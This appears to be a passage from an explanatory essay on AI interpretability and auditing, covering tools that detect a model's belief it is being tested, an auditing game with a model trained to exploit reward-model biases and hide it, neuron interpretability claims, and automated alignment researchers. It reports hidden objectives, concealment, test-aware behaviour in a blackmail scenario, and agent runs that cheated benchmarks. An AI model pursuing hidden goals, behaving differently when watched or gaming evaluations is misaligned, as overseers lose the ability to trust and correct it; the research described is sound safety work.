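|---|---|---|
| Using test prompts instead of real conversations | Higher on most tests | Yes, because test prompts often look like tests |
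| Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise | Yes, because the text now looks less like a test |
| Adding or subtracting an internal direction for "this is a test" | Higher or lower as expected on all six tests | Probably not, at least where Claude's response stayed much the same |

The last change is the most informative. The researchers obtained the direction by comparing Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested with its activations on a similar prompt without that statement. The verbalizer evidently detected the direction they added, but it would have done so whether the direction represented a belief that Claude was being tested or just the topic of testing.

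The method did badly in one case where the right answer was close to known. In the blackmail scenario, Claude often wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions indicated this awareness less often than Claude's own words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. However, they also found that descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's statement didn't mention a test.

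They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests but can't give the probability that Claude believes it is in a test. If one test scores much higher than another, an auditor can still make its prompts more realistic, run it again and observe directly whether Claude behaves differently. That wouldn't establish what Claude believed the first time.

### An auditing game with a known answer

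Unlike in these cases, we can tell how many investigations failed in an *auditing game*, because its makers know the answer and can count the attempts. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the list, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

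Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

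In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the response, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The invented documents weren't in the NLA's training data, but the NLA was a copy of the modified model, so it may have contained some information from them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from an earlier study, plus a clause the researchers added to credit evidence from the model's internals. The added clause seems fair, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA from a later layer didn't mention reward models, though it did mention some of the individual biases. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such earlier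 finding to help them choose a layer.

When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the later stages, but here an NLA helped.

A success rate of 13% may be more useful than it sounds, because an agent can easily repeat an audit. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will find the cause about 94% of the time. But Anna would then have 20 reports, most of which missed the cause, and would have to work out which one to believe. The makers of the game can identify the right report because they know the answer. In a real audit, she would need evidence she could inspect, like the half-translated conversations. If she worked for the developer, she could search the training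 data for the Oxford paper, but an outsider usually couldn't.

The people who built the model understood it before the game began, but it is less clear whether a winning agent did. Identifying the cause should have helped the agent predict the model's other odd habits, yet NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. This is only weak evidence against understanding, because the agents may not have known what the invented paper listed.

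The paper's list of 52 biases is a good way to test what a person has learned from reading a winning report. Training covered only 47 of them. A reader who understands that the model is trying to please reward models as the paper describes them will suspect that it also acts on the other five, and can check by talking to it. Someone who has learned only the phrase "reward-model bias" has no reason to check.

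### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at the startup Goodfire, claimed to have found, partly with AI help, that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the view that single neurons are mostly unintelligible, a view he had helped establish. He started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

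According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, but deciding what counts as one meaning adds more uncertainty.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. This explanation does well on other pictures, since the neuron also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron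 does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

For Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, he gives preliminary estimates for neuron *poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

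He also describes how an AI tool can get the count wrong. One neuron seemed to respond to the *Titanic* and to various unrelated subjects, but in many of the unrelated passages the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Correcting such mistakes takes human insight, but a resourceful person can find something in common among almost any collection of examples, so the resulting explanation is worth little until it predicts new ones.

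The jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress because, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different subject models and use different standards. The 2023 figure is based on how well GPT-4's labels scored, while the 2026 figure depends on whether a neuron seems to have one main job.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture." It also reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose. According to Hindustan Times, he also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but, in combination with a neuron for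 socks, form part of a plan to take over the world.

### What other researchers have found since

Earlier work had pointed in the same direction as Cammarata's. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It comes from the same company, and Cammarata is a co-author. The team had AI agents experiment on neurons of another Qwen model and write descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Both results involve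 real predictions about new cases, but the 95% comes from comparisons with random text, which rarely contains the near misses that Huang and colleagues used to expose false labels. The team also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model has two unrelated meanings if judged by what triggers it, but only one if judged by what it adds. It adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

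Tigges and colleagues found that one model could do without the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in its specialised sub-networks. In an outside test published on 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

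That number partly supports Nanda's objection. If each of 286,000 neurons had one clear label, reading the labels involved in a single token, at five seconds each, would take about 400 hours. The same neurons form about 41 billion pairs, any of which might matter in combination.

None of this replicates the essay's main figures. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim but has not yet published results. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim rests on judgements by Cammarata and his AI tools about what belongs together. He writes that a modernised version of the old image model is the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. After thousands of hours of study he may well be right, but a feeling of understanding can be mistaken, as it was for people who thought they understood zips until they had to explain them.

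### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can also change how a model behaves without explaining it to anyone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent worked on one problem at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, produced the data, trained the target model for about half an hour, checked the benchmark scores and tried again.

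Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and worked on larger models. The best agents outscored 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could revise their proposals many times after submitting them and the humans couldn't, so the study's researchers warn against treating this as a direct comparison of scientific ability. A later check classified 39 of 1,601 agent runs as cheating, for instance by repeating a method to benefit from lucky variation.

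In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 solutions and settled on one with about 2,400 training examples. As measured by an automated audit, that solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training process.

A person can find out what such a method does by reading the agent's proposal, and she could read all 2,400 examples in about a week of work. It is harder to say why those examples reduce deception, or whether they mainly teach the model to do well on tests for deception. The results in the paper's summary all concern whether the methods work. Success on new benchmarks and larger models makes a narrow effect less likely but doesn't identify the cause. To test a person's understanding, someone could remove half of the examples, or replace them with another kind, and ask her to predict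 the scores.

*Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a report in The Decoder, describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability, two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic then tried the best method on its production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company suspects that the way the production model expresses preferences may be responsible. People who understood why the method worked on the experiment's small models would have been better able to foresee this.

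In the August experiments, Yueh-Han and colleagues found that starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results, and they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) announced the work under a broader title than the paper now has. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because the agents depended on benchmarks that showed whether a fix had worked. The paper contrasts problems that have such benchmarks with ones that are hard to supervise, including eliciting a model's latent knowledge. To improve explanations in the same way, agents would need a score that rises only when an explanation becomes truer, and nobody has such a score for most of a model's internal states.
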